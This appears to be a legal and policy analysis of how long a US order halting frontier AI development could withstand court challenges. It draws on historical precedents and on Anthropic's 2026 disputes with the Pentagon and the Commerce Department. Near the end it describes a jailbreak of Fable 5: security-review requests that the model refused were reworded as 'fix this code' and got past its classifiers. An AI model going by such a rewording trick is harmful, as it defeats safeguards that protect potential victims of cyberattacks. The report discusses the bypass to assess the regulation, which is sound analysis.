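The Washington ruling is the more encouraging one for a government that wants time. The judges left a contested measure in force because the stakes were high and the law was unclear, without finding that the government was likely to win. A halt order could benefit from the same caution. However, a halt would not involve the military's choice of suppliers, which the court weighed most heavily, and the harm would hardly be "contained" if the order stopped several of the country's most valuable companies.

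The court agreed to hear the case quickly but still took months to decide it. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows oral argument on 19 May, followed by two more rounds of written argument. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested at the hearing that AI's unpredictability was itself a reason to see a risk, and that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". On 25 September, 200 days after Anthropic filed, Katsas and Rao ruled for the government, holding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

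On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

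The government appealed the California injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit, and the Ninth Circuit had not ruled when Lin gave final judgment in August.

### What speeds a developer up

Frontier developers can afford to have lawyers ready before an order arrives. The cover of Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists seven lawyers in San Francisco and Washington, all from the large firm WilmerHale. Allies can be ready too. Anthropic's emergency motion appeared on the D.C. Circuit's docket at 11.15 p.m., and a group of think tanks and technology writers filed a request to support it less than 90 minutes later. Former judges, retired military officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, and the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein also filed briefs for the company.

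A company can also choose where to sue. Federal law generally allows a suit against federal officials in the plaintiff's home district, in Washington or where the events took place. A developer based in San Francisco could therefore sue in the court where Anthropic won. The government can limit the choice by using a statute that sends challenges to a particular court, as the 2018 supply chain act does. If the government can choose between statutes, where each one allows challenges may matter as much as its wording.

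Measurable losses also help a developer's case. Anthropic could name cancelled deals and put a figure on them within days. A halted developer would have even clearer evidence, such as the daily cost of idle chips and the delay to a planned model. The government might answer that a paused training run can resume from its last saved copy, so the company loses only time. A judge may well consider lost time a serious injury in an industry where rivals release new models every few weeks, although that argument is weaker if the order stops all the rivals too.

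A developer's public statements can weaken its case. The D.C. Circuit used Amodei's reassurances to customers against Anthropic. If a developer had publicly called for slower AI development, it could expect the government to quote this in its first brief. The developer could reply that it wanted a lawful and coordinated slowdown, but it would have more trouble describing a month's pause as ruinous.

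### Deference and secret evidence

Judges usually defer to the government on national security, but the California case shows how a government can lose that deference. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had suggested using the DPA to compel its services, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. The day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Officials also prepared the written justification after Hegseth had announced the decision. Lin concluded that the stated reason was a pretext.

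A government that wanted a halt to survive would therefore gather its evidence first, describe the danger consistently and apply the order to every developer with a comparable system. It would also avoid insulting the companies on social media, which would deprive them of the retaliation claim that was most important to winning the California case. But this preparation takes time, and a government responding to a sudden emergency might have only a day or two.

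Secret evidence could slow the developer more than deference alone would. Judges can read classified material without showing it to the company, and IEEPA expressly allows this when a court reviews a decision made under it. The company's lawyers may need security clearances to see even part of the file. The judge may then hear only the government's side on the most important question, how dangerous the model is.

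Access to the government's evidence mattered a great deal in the California case. The government claimed in its main memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic first saw the memorandum on 17 March, in the government's written response. Three days later it filed sworn statements that it had no access to models once the Pentagon had installed them. At the hearing on 24 March, the government's lawyer could not point to any evidence that Anthropic could alter its products without the Pentagon's consent. If the memorandum had been classified, Anthropic might not have known what to rebut.

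### Fewer claims under export law

Companies usually challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside decisions that break the law or lack a reasoned explanation. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's actions under that law from this kind of review. A developer that received an "is informed" letter ordering it to stop would therefore have to argue that the order violated the Constitution or was ultra vires, meaning beyond the issuing official's legal powers. Arguing that the department had misread the statute or ignored the evidence would not be enough.

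Ultra vires claims rarely succeed. The challenger must generally show that the official acted entirely outside the powers Congress granted and violated a specific prohibition in the law. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. Lin rejected Anthropic's ultra vires claim in the California case, though the company won almost everything else. Anthropic had mentioned several procurement statutes but had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. A developer facing a halt might do better if it could point to an explicit limit in the statute.

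The constitutional claims are also less certain than they were for Anthropic. A halt order written in neutral terms might not look like retaliation for speech, and the argument that training is speech remains untested. Due process normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government deprives it of something important, except in urgent circumstances. Lin found no urgency in Anthropic's case, but a government that ordered a halt would say that urgency was its whole reason for doing so.

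A halt ordered under export law would therefore be harder to challenge, but that law is a poor fit for purely domestic training. The DPA fits better, but it does not close off ordinary judicial review in the same way. A president could issue orders under both at once, as Hegseth did with the two supply chain statutes, which might force the developer to defeat both in court.

### What *Trump v. CASA* changes

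Until recently, a single district judge could block a federal policy for everyone in the country. In *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court held that such universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress has given the courts. Judges may still give complete relief to the people or companies that sue.

This does little to help the government when the developer itself sues, because complete relief for the developer means being able to start training again. If the developer rents its chips, a judge could also stop the government from punishing the data centre's owner for serving it. Similarly, the California injunction protected only Anthropic but bound all 17 agencies that the company had sued and shown to be involved. Lin left out the Executive Office of the President because there was no evidence that it had done anything to carry out the ban.

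The ruling matters more for developers that do not sue. If one company won an injunction, the halt would still bind its rivals until they obtained their own. The handful of frontier developers could copy a successful complaint in a day, so the rivals might not stay bound for long. In the meantime, the company keenest to continue would be the only one training, and those that had accepted the pause would fall behind. That would be a poor result for a government that wanted a safer pace, and it would give even the companies willing to pause a reason to sue.

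*CASA* left open whether a court can still set aside an agency's action for everyone under the APA. If it can, one developer's victory might release every developer from the order. That would not be possible if the order were issued under export law, where the APA's review provisions do not apply.

### The fastest and slowest paths

The table compares an estimate of the fastest realistic challenge with Anthropic's two cases. It counts from the day the order takes effect. For the California case that was 27 February, and for the Washington case it was 4 March, when Anthropic received the notice.

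| Step | Fastest realistic path | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goes to court | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 5 |
| First ruling on relief | Day 3, TRO granted | Day 27, injunction granted | Day 35, stay refused |
| Measure suspended | Day 3 | Day 34 | Not suspended |
| Ruling on the full case | Months later | Day 181, for Anthropic | Day 205, for the government |

A developer could get the order suspended in three days only if the judge treated the case as a pure question of law and the appeals court did not intervene. If the appeals court instead granted a one-week administrative stay of the judge's ruling and then sided with the developer, the halt would last about ten days in total, with a brief interruption between the ruling and the stay.

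A more likely path resembles the California case without the initial delay. If the developer sued on the second day, the judge took 17 days and the ruling was put on hold for a week, work would resume on day 26, close to the 23 days that the August 2021 eviction order lasted. Allowing for a faster judge or a slower appeal, a reasonable estimate is that a purely domestic halt would last two to five weeks if a large developer opposed it from the start.

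The order would last longest if the courts refused early relief or suspended that relief during an appeal, leaving the order in force until a final ruling. Judging by the Washington case, a final ruling would take at least 200 days even if the court hurried, and longer if the full court or the Supreme Court then took the case. A halt of that length is most likely if the order rests on export law, the evidence is secret, and the country is at war or has just suffered an attack involving AI. It is much less likely if the government is only generally worried about the pace of research.

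## How long did earlier contested orders last?

Contested government orders have lasted from no time to more than five years. Of eight well-known examples, four lasted less than two months and the other four lasted more than four months. Plaintiffs who sued promptly usually got a first ruling within a few weeks, as Anthropic did in California. The orders that lasted longest were ones that judges refused to suspend, or that stayed in force after losing in court because a higher court stepped in or officials reissued them.

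The table shows how many days each order lasted, from when it took effect until a court suspended it or the government gave it up. If a higher court put that court's ruling on hold, the count continues. The last two rows show the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic.

| Order | Legal basis | Days in force | How it ended | Was its purpose served? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, 8 April 1952 | The president's constitutional powers | 55 | Supreme Court ruled against it | Partly: the mills ran until the ruling, then a strike closed them |
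| Restraint on *The Progressive*, 9 March 1979 | Atomic Energy Act, through a court order | 192 | Government gave up after a newspaper printed similar secrets | For six months only |
| Gulf drilling moratorium, 28 May 2010 | Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act | 137, including 20 under an injunction | Government lifted it | Largely: new safety rules were ready |
| Controls on gun files, May 2013 | Arms Export Control Act | About 1,900 | Settlement | Barely: copies stayed online |
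| First travel ban, 27 January 2017 | Immigration and Nationality Act | 7 | Temporary restraining order | No, though a third version survived |
| WeChat and TikTok bans, 6 August 2020 | IEEPA | 0 | Injunctions before they took effect | No |
| Emergency tariffs, 4 February 2025 | IEEPA | 381 | Supreme Court ruled against them | Partly: they raised money that importers could seek back |
| Revolution Wind stop-work order, 22 August 2025 | Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act | 31 | Preliminary injunction | No: construction resumed |
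| Government ban on Anthropic, 27 February 2026 | Presidential directive and a supply chain statute | 34 | Preliminary injunction | Partly: some agencies and customers cut ties |
| Second designation of Anthropic, 4 March 2026 | Supply chain act of 2018 | More than 250 | Still in force in mid-November | Yes, so far |

The strength of the government's legal case was a poor guide to how long an order lasted. No statute authorized President Truman's steel seizure, yet it lasted nearly eight weeks. The government lost the tariff case at every level of the courts, but the tariffs lasted more than a year. The first travel ban lasted a week, although the Supreme Court later upheld a similar policy.

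### Losing in court but keeping the order

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike. A few hours before it was due to start, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) recounts that the companies obeyed under protest and sued. The government did not claim that any statute authorised the seizure. The Defense Production Act then contained a procedure for taking property, but the government called it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

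A district judge issued an injunction on 30 April, 22 days after the seizure. The appeals court stayed it the same day. On 3 May the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case without waiting for the appeals court to decide it, and on 2 June it ruled against Truman. The seizure lasted 55 days, 33 of them after the injunction was issued.

In a brief order also titled *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court made its own stay conditional on Sawyer not changing the workers' terms of employment while the case continued. Truman had been pressing the two sides to settle by warning that neither would like the terms the government might set. The condition removed that threat, and talks on 3 and 4 May failed. A court might similarly leave an AI halt in place but forbid officials to inspect the developer's models, which would prevent some of the work the delay was meant to allow.

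Truman (1952), in *Special Message to the Congress on the Steel Strike*, said he had kept the mills running for more than 150 days without a labour contract. But the union had voluntarily postponed its strike for 99 of those days, before the seizure began. The workers walked out the day the Supreme Court ruled and stayed out for nearly eight weeks, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steel Seizure Case*.

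Congress made little use of the extra time. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again 12 days later, inviting it to choose another solution, but it took no action. After losing in court, he asked for a law allowing him to seize the mills. The Senate rejected this 47 to 32, then voted 49 to 30 to ask him to use the Taft-Hartley Act, an existing labour law under which courts could forbid a strike for up to 80 days. Truman thought that was unfair to workers who had already waited, and doubted that it would restart production. But if a court order had worked, it would have kept the mills open longer than the seizure did.

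The army could keep using the steel produced during the 55-day seizure, whatever the courts decided later. The benefit of an AI halt may be less lasting, because a laboratory may be able to make up some of the lost time.

The tariffs followed the same course over a longer period. The first took effect on Chinese goods on 4 February 2025, and much broader ones followed in April. The Court of International Trade ruled against them on 28 May, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold the next day. In August the appeals court agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but left them in place so the government could appeal to the Supreme Court, which ruled on 20 February 2026, 268 days after the trade court's ruling.

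Courts could tolerate that delay partly because the government can refund a tariff. A judge would have less reason to leave a halt in place during an appeal, because the government could not give a laboratory back the time it lost. The government would respond that a catastrophe would also be irreversible.

The early plaintiffs in the tariff cases were mostly small businesses and a dozen states. Most large importers had more money at stake but also more to fear from an angry administration, and they stayed out of court for months. AI developers that depend on federal contracts and chip licences might also delay suing for the same reason.

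### Issuing the order again

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an oil spill. On 28 May the Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on drilling new deepwater wells, which stopped work on 33 wells. Companies that supplied ships and services to the rigs sued on 7 June. Judge Martin Feldman (2010), in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al*, blocked the moratorium on 22 June, 25 days after it began.

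Feldman objected mainly to how officials had justified the moratorium. In their safety report, they claimed that seven experts chosen through the National Academy of Engineering had reviewed its recommendations. Five of the experts said they had never agreed to a blanket six-month ban. The draft they had seen would have covered exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet, while the final order applied below 500 feet. In the report, officials neither explained the change nor said how long it would take to introduce the new safety measures.

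Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced on the day of the ruling that he would issue a new order. Six days later, his officials told the industry the same thing at a meeting in Washington. Judge Leslie Southwick (2013) later recounted in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* that one drilling company's lawyer took this as a warning not to spend money on restarting.

The warning seems to have worked. The government asked for a stay of Feldman's injunction, but on 8 July the Fifth Circuit refused in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010) because the government had not shown that anyone was likely to resume drilling. The rigs were still idle after this second loss in court.

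On 12 July Salazar withdrew the May order and replaced it with one that had the same scope, a fuller explanation and much more evidence. He lifted the new order on 12 October. The halt lasted 137 days, although an injunction was in force for 20 of them.

Feldman found the department in contempt and awarded the companies about $530,000 in legal costs. The Fifth Circuit reversed him. Southwick agreed that officials had intended to restore the moratorium from the moment Feldman suspended it, but the injunction had barred them only from enforcing the May order. Legal Planet's *Fifth Circuit reverses Gulf of Mexico moratorium contempt ruling* (2012), a law blog post, approved of the reversal on the grounds that Feldman had found flaws in the procedure and not ruled the moratorium itself unlawful.

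A government that copied this tactic might not avoid contempt as Interior did. The Washington Examiner's *Court rules Interior didn't violate judge's order* reports that Southwick wrote that contempt would have been easier to support if the injunction had "explicitly prohibited the end-run taken by Interior". A judge who suspended an AI halt could forbid any equivalent order on the same grounds.

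Of the cases here, the moratorium was closest in purpose to many proposed AI halts. It was meant to gain time to make a dangerous activity safer, and it did that fairly well. *Salazar* (2010), from the U.S. Department of the Interior, reports that by October the department had issued new drilling rules and held eight public forums, and that the industry had better equipment for containing a blowout. Engineers had also sealed the damaged well, which freed ships and crews to respond to another spill. The department said more work remained but thought the risk was now low enough for drilling to resume.

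Drilling did not resume as soon as the order ended. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts moratorium on deep-water drilling in Gulf of Mexico* (2010) reported fears of a "de facto moratorium" while companies worked through the new requirements. The government's first approval of a new deepwater well of the kind it had suspended came at the end of February 2011. The government could keep control after lifting the order because offshore drillers already needed its permits. AI developers need no permit to train a model, so the government would have no comparable control after a halt ended unless Congress created it.

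Salazar could reissue his order because more evidence and a better explanation answered Feldman's objections. Better evidence and explanation would do little for a halt order that failed because the statute did not allow it. The president would then have to find a different statute or design a narrower order.

Trump's travel ban went through three versions. The first, signed on 27 January 2017, barred most people from seven mainly Muslim countries from entering the United States for 90 days and took effect immediately. A judge in Seattle suspended it on 3 February. The second version, signed on 6 March, exempted people who already had visas and gave ten days' notice. Judges in Hawaii and Maryland suspended its main provisions on or just before the day they were due to take effect, though the Supreme Court let part of it operate from late June. The third version followed a worldwide review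 of vetting procedures. The Supreme Court let it take full effect on 4 December 2017 and upheld it the next year. The government took just over ten months to get from the first order to one that survived, which is far too long for a president worried about a few dangerous weeks.

A new justification can also fail quickly. In August 2025 the Interior Department stopped construction of Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm near Rhode Island that was about 80 per cent complete, citing unspecified national security concerns. Judge Royce Lamberth suspended the order after 31 days. On 22 December the department stopped the project again, along with four others, this time citing classified military reports. Lamberth suspended that order for Revolution Wind on 12 January 2026, after 21 days, 10 fewer than the first order had lasted.

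On the day the Supreme Court ended the emergency tariffs, Trump announced a temporary global tariff under another law, section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That law explicitly allows import surcharges for up to 150 days, or longer if Congress extends them. No statute explicitly allows an AI halt, so a president who lost in court over a halt ordered under the Defense Production Act would have only weaker laws to turn to.

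### When the danger outweighs the doubt

In two cases the government kept its restriction for a long time because judges accepted that wrongly lifting it would be worse than wrongly keeping it.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government asked a federal court to block publication. The judge issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March and replaced it with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, the date given in his June ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). A court imposed the restraint, not a president, but the case is the best example of how a judge might think about an AI halt.

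In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren thought a magazine article about bomb design might help a medium-sized country get a bomb sooner by saving its scientists from dead ends. He did not think it would let someone build one in a basement. The magazine's side argued that other countries would work out the design eventually. Warren replied that "time itself may be very important" with weapons of mass destruction.

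He then compared the two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war, which no later ruling could correct. He called this a "disparity of risk". A government defending an AI halt would almost certainly make the same comparison, and would want the judge to accept it within days.

Warren could rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly restricts the communication of nuclear weapons data and allows courts to issue injunctions. He also had a sworn statement from Hans Bethe, a leading nuclear physicist, that parts of the article described the essential design of thermonuclear weapons and did not appear in the public literature. Other experts disagreed. Warren considered appointing a panel to advise him but decided that it would only add more opinions. An AI halt would have no equivalent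 statute, and the experts might be at least as divided.

The restraint stayed in force while the magazine appealed. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an amateur interest in nuclear weapons, that included a diagram of a hydrogen bomb. The reporter Robert Gillette wrote that it appeared to go far beyond any earlier public disclosure. The government abandoned its case the next day, 192 days after the first restraining order. The government had stopped one publisher from revealing the secret, but other people were still working it out. A halt that covered only American laboratories would face the same problem if foreign developers were close behind.

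Defense Distributed, a Texas company that promotes homemade guns, had a much longer wait. It posted computer files for printing plastic guns and gun parts in late 2012. In May 2013 the State Department wrote that posting them might have been an illegal export, advised the company to remove them and told it to apply for an official ruling on whether the files needed a licence. The company complied. Judge Robert Lasnik notes in *Washington v. U.S. Dep't of State* (2018) that the department then failed to make timely rulings. Defense Distributed sued on 6 May 2015, and a month later the department decided that some of the files needed approval.

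A district judge refused an injunction, and the appeals court upheld his decision on 20 September 2016. Judge Eugene Davis's majority opinion in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* held that the public interest in national security outweighed the harm to the company. As the National Law Review pointed out, the opinion did not decide whether the restriction was lawful. According to Lawfare, the questions it left open included whether the files were protected speech and whether posting them online was an "export". More than three years after the letter, no appeals court had answered either question.

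Releasing the files would have been permanent, whereas the court could later reverse its refusal of an injunction. The same reasoning helped opponents of the files when the government changed its position. In 2018 the State Department settled the case and agreed to allow publication, issuing its approval on 27 July. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued three days later. Judge Lasnik granted them a restraining order on 31 July, the day before the company planned to release the files. Courts can therefore act within a day to prevent an irreversible act. In a halt case, the government would argue that resuming training would be irreversible, and the developer would have to persuade the judge that it could safely stop again later.

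The restriction achieved little because people had downloaded the files about 100,000 times before the company removed them in 2013, and copies remained available elsewhere. A halt to AI development might remain in force for years and achieve just as little if the important algorithms had already spread.

A request to block a restriction can also become moot if the government moves the restriction to another agency during the lawsuit, as happened to Defense Distributed. By 2021 the government had transferred control of most of these files from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, Judge Robert Pitman (2023) dismissed the company's request for an injunction as moot because the State Department no longer regulated the files at issue, and the company hadn't sued the Commerce Department, which did. Pitman stressed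 that officials had planned the change since 2015 and had not made it in response to the lawsuit. A judge would probably be less willing to dismiss a developer's request if the government moved an AI halt from one department to another a week after the developer sued.

### Why some orders failed within days

The WeChat and TikTok bans never took effect. Trump signed both orders on 6 August 2020, using IEEPA to prohibit dealings with the two Chinese-owned apps from 20 September, which gave opponents 45 days' notice. A group of WeChat users sued on 21 August and won an injunction the day before the WeChat ban was due to begin. The government postponed the first part of the TikTok ban by a week while the company negotiated a sale, and a judge in Washington suspended it on 27 September, hours before the new deadline.

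A president who wanted time would therefore make a halt order take effect at once, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills. Doing so means acting before lawyers have finished checking the order. The first travel ban was so hurried that officials disagreed over whether it covered permanent residents returning home, and the confusion helped its challengers.

The evidence that speech claims shorten an order is mixed. They helped the WeChat users because the judge saw serious First Amendment questions in shutting down the main way many Chinese-speaking Americans communicate. They did not help *The Progressive* or Defense Distributed, whose speech the government could link to weapons. TikTok won its first injunction without relying on the First Amendment, because IEEPA exempts informational materials and personal communications. In 2024, Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's owner to sell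 the app or see it banned, and the Supreme Court later upheld it unanimously despite the company's speech claim. A developer making a speech claim could expect more success against an order with weak statutory authority than against one that Congress had clearly authorised.

The government cannot rely on a national security rationale either. The judges accepted it in the bomb and gun-file cases, where officials described a specific harm in sworn statements, but it failed in the first Revolution Wind case, where the order barely explained the concern.

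Money has a clearer effect on how soon a company sues than on how long the order lasts. The steel companies went to court within hours of the seizure. The Danish energy company Ørsted and its partner sued over Revolution Wind in 13 days, when the delay was costing them more than $2 million a day. Defense Distributed took two years to sue. But the steel companies could not prevent a stay, and the Gulf companies' early victory did not get the rigs drilling again. Frontier AI developers are rich enough to sue at once, so the government would need a stay or a second order to make a halt last longer than a few weeks.

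### How far the comparison holds

Courts first ruled against the travel ban after 7 days, the steel seizure after 22, the Gulf moratorium after 25 and the Revolution Wind order after 31. All but the travel ban fit the estimate of two to five weeks for a domestic halt that a large developer opposes from the start. A stay like the one in the 1952 steel case could extend the halt to about two months, and a successful second order like Salazar's could extend it to four or five months.

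But these cases are famous because somebody fought the orders in court. If a company quietly obeys a doubtful order, there may be no judgment to study, and the order can last as long as officials want. Other orders are missing from the cases because government lawyers stopped them or officials withdrew them after complaints. Eight litigated cases therefore cannot show how long an average order lasts. They are a better guide to a halt that developers are certain to challenge than to one that some of them would welcome.

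None of the orders was meant to stop research inside a company. The restrictions on *The Progressive* and Defense Distributed prevented publication, but Morland and the gun designers could keep working. The orders on drilling and wind farms stopped work at sea, where an inspector could see whether a rig was operating. A laboratory ordered to stop a training run might still let its staff analyse old results, improve their code or plan the next run, and the government would have trouble finding out.

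AI developers could also restart much faster than the Gulf's drillers. A drilling company had to bring back crews and equipment, so the threat of a second moratorium kept it idle even after the injunction. A developer that had saved its model could resume training within hours of a favourable ruling, and would have good reason to do so even if it expected a new order the following week.

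## What happened when Washington had AI models withdrawn in June 2026?

The closest the United States has come to a halt order is a letter the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. Within five hours, the company had withdrawn its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all customers. Fable 5 stayed offline for 19 days, and the government lifted its restrictions before any court ruled on them.

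### Ninety minutes' notice

Anthropic had released Fable and Mythos three days earlier. They were the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look dangerous, such as those for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to the trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI to defend against cyberattacks.

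On Thursday evening, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m. on Friday, they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. They mentioned a national security threat but, according to a source at Anthropic, gave no details. Anthropic left the models running.

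The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5.21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. This covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as well as foreigners living in the United States who were not permanent residents. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

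The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut everyone out. Fable was offline by about 10 p.m. Officials had intended this. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a call that evening in which Amodei told Lutnick that the company would not be able to keep the model available. "That's the point," Lutnick replied. He had used a rule about foreigners to take a product away from Americans as well, without having to claim the power to do so.

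### Did the bypass matter?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly made the government's case. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had shown that Fable's safeguards could be bypassed, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks thought the jailbreak gave users "operability of a cyber weapon" and called the export control a last resort.

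Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. A couple of weeks earlier, the White House had threatened the company with export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. In Axios' *They screwed us*, a source close to Anthropic said that the organisation was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had cut off its access without needing a threat. An administration official complained in the same article that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released Fable anyway.

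Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. Before the launch, the company had worked with the government, Britain's AI Security Institute and outside testers for thousands of hours, and none of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had warned publicly that narrower jailbreaks would be found. The demonstration it had seen used Fable to find a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding and argued that recalling models over a bypass this narrow would stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

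Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it. Moussouris said the researchers had asked the models to review open-source code with known flaws, and new code with planted flaws, for security problems. Fable refused. The researchers then asked it to "fix this code", and it did. They turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps. Moussouris thought this was what defenders ask AI models to do every day.

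Anthropic later ran the same material through other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case the Amazon researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could produce that too.

These results show that the demonstration itself gave attackers nothing new, but they don't fully address the government's worry that the safeguards didn't work. In thezvi's analogy, a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, which hurts nobody but shows that the cage doesn't work. If rewording a request was enough to get past the classifiers, a patient attacker might reach the abilities that made Mythos too dangerous to sell openly. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were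 not a threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, which also explains why the government acted against only one company.

Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it argued that the Amazon technique had unblocked only requests in this margin, not dangerous ones. thezvi suggested testing this on real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models cannot, to see whether someone using the technique on Fable could exploit it. Anthropic's published comparison instead tested whether weaker models could repeat what Amazon had already done. A US official said the government ran its own tests, but the legal scholar Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that the government disclosed no specific national security finding.

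Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, traces the disagreement to two views of when a government should restrict a model. The first, which Anthropic was arguing, is that it should act only if the model lets an adversary do something that existing tools do not. The second is that a dangerous ability is reason enough to act, even if similar models already have it, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the second view, but it would apply to almost every frontier model.

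The public evidence favours Anthropic. Most of it comes from Anthropic or from an expert Anthropic gave the report to, but a group of other security experts also told the administration in writing that leading rival models had the same weakness. The government may have had better evidence that it kept secret. If it did, the secrecy made the order harder to defend in public.

### How access came back

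Both sides started negotiating immediately. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke several times that weekend with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. On Monday 15 June, Anthropic's security researchers met government specialists in Washington. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, asked for an exemption for British users. The administration refused, and an official said exempting any country would be "completely illogical".

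According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Anthropic arrived hoping to prove it had already solved the problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and the National Security Agency (NSA) did not think its changes were good enough and pushed for more. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company acknowledges that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also reports that the Center's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That finding is hard to reconcile with a need to take the model offline.

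Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos, came back before its public one, Fable. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and let Anthropic restore Mythos to a list of approved organisations and, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, to their foreign employees. The list covered more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. The order was in force for 18 days, and Fable was unavailable for 19.

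Besides making repairs, Anthropic agreed to give officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, tell them about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for government research. None of these commitments was necessary to block the Amazon technique. Lutnick mentioned one such commitment, to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", in the letter that partly restored Mythos, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

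The shutdown also interrupted safety work. The companies in Project Glasswing lost a tool they were using to find and repair flaws in their systems. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing. Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have helped fix the safeguards, could not lawfully use the models they needed to study.

### Was the letter lawful?

The Commerce Department sends "is informed" letters fairly often, mainly to stop particular Chinese customers from getting chips and chipmaking equipment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the method as familiar but the breadth of this letter as unprecedented. Other letters had restricted the sale of products to named buyers, whereas this one covered the use of a service by any foreigner.

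Lutnick relied partly on section 744.22 of the export regulations, which concerns exports that military intelligence agencies in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, might use. Harvard Law Review found it an odd basis for restricting everyone from Canadian programmers to British civil servants, and noted that the letter did not identify any military intelligence use that the models made possible. The government could have argued that a model open to foreigners in general is open to Chinese spies posing as someone else. But according to Axios, Anthropic was already blocking users in hostile countries, so officials would have needed to show that these blocks were failing.

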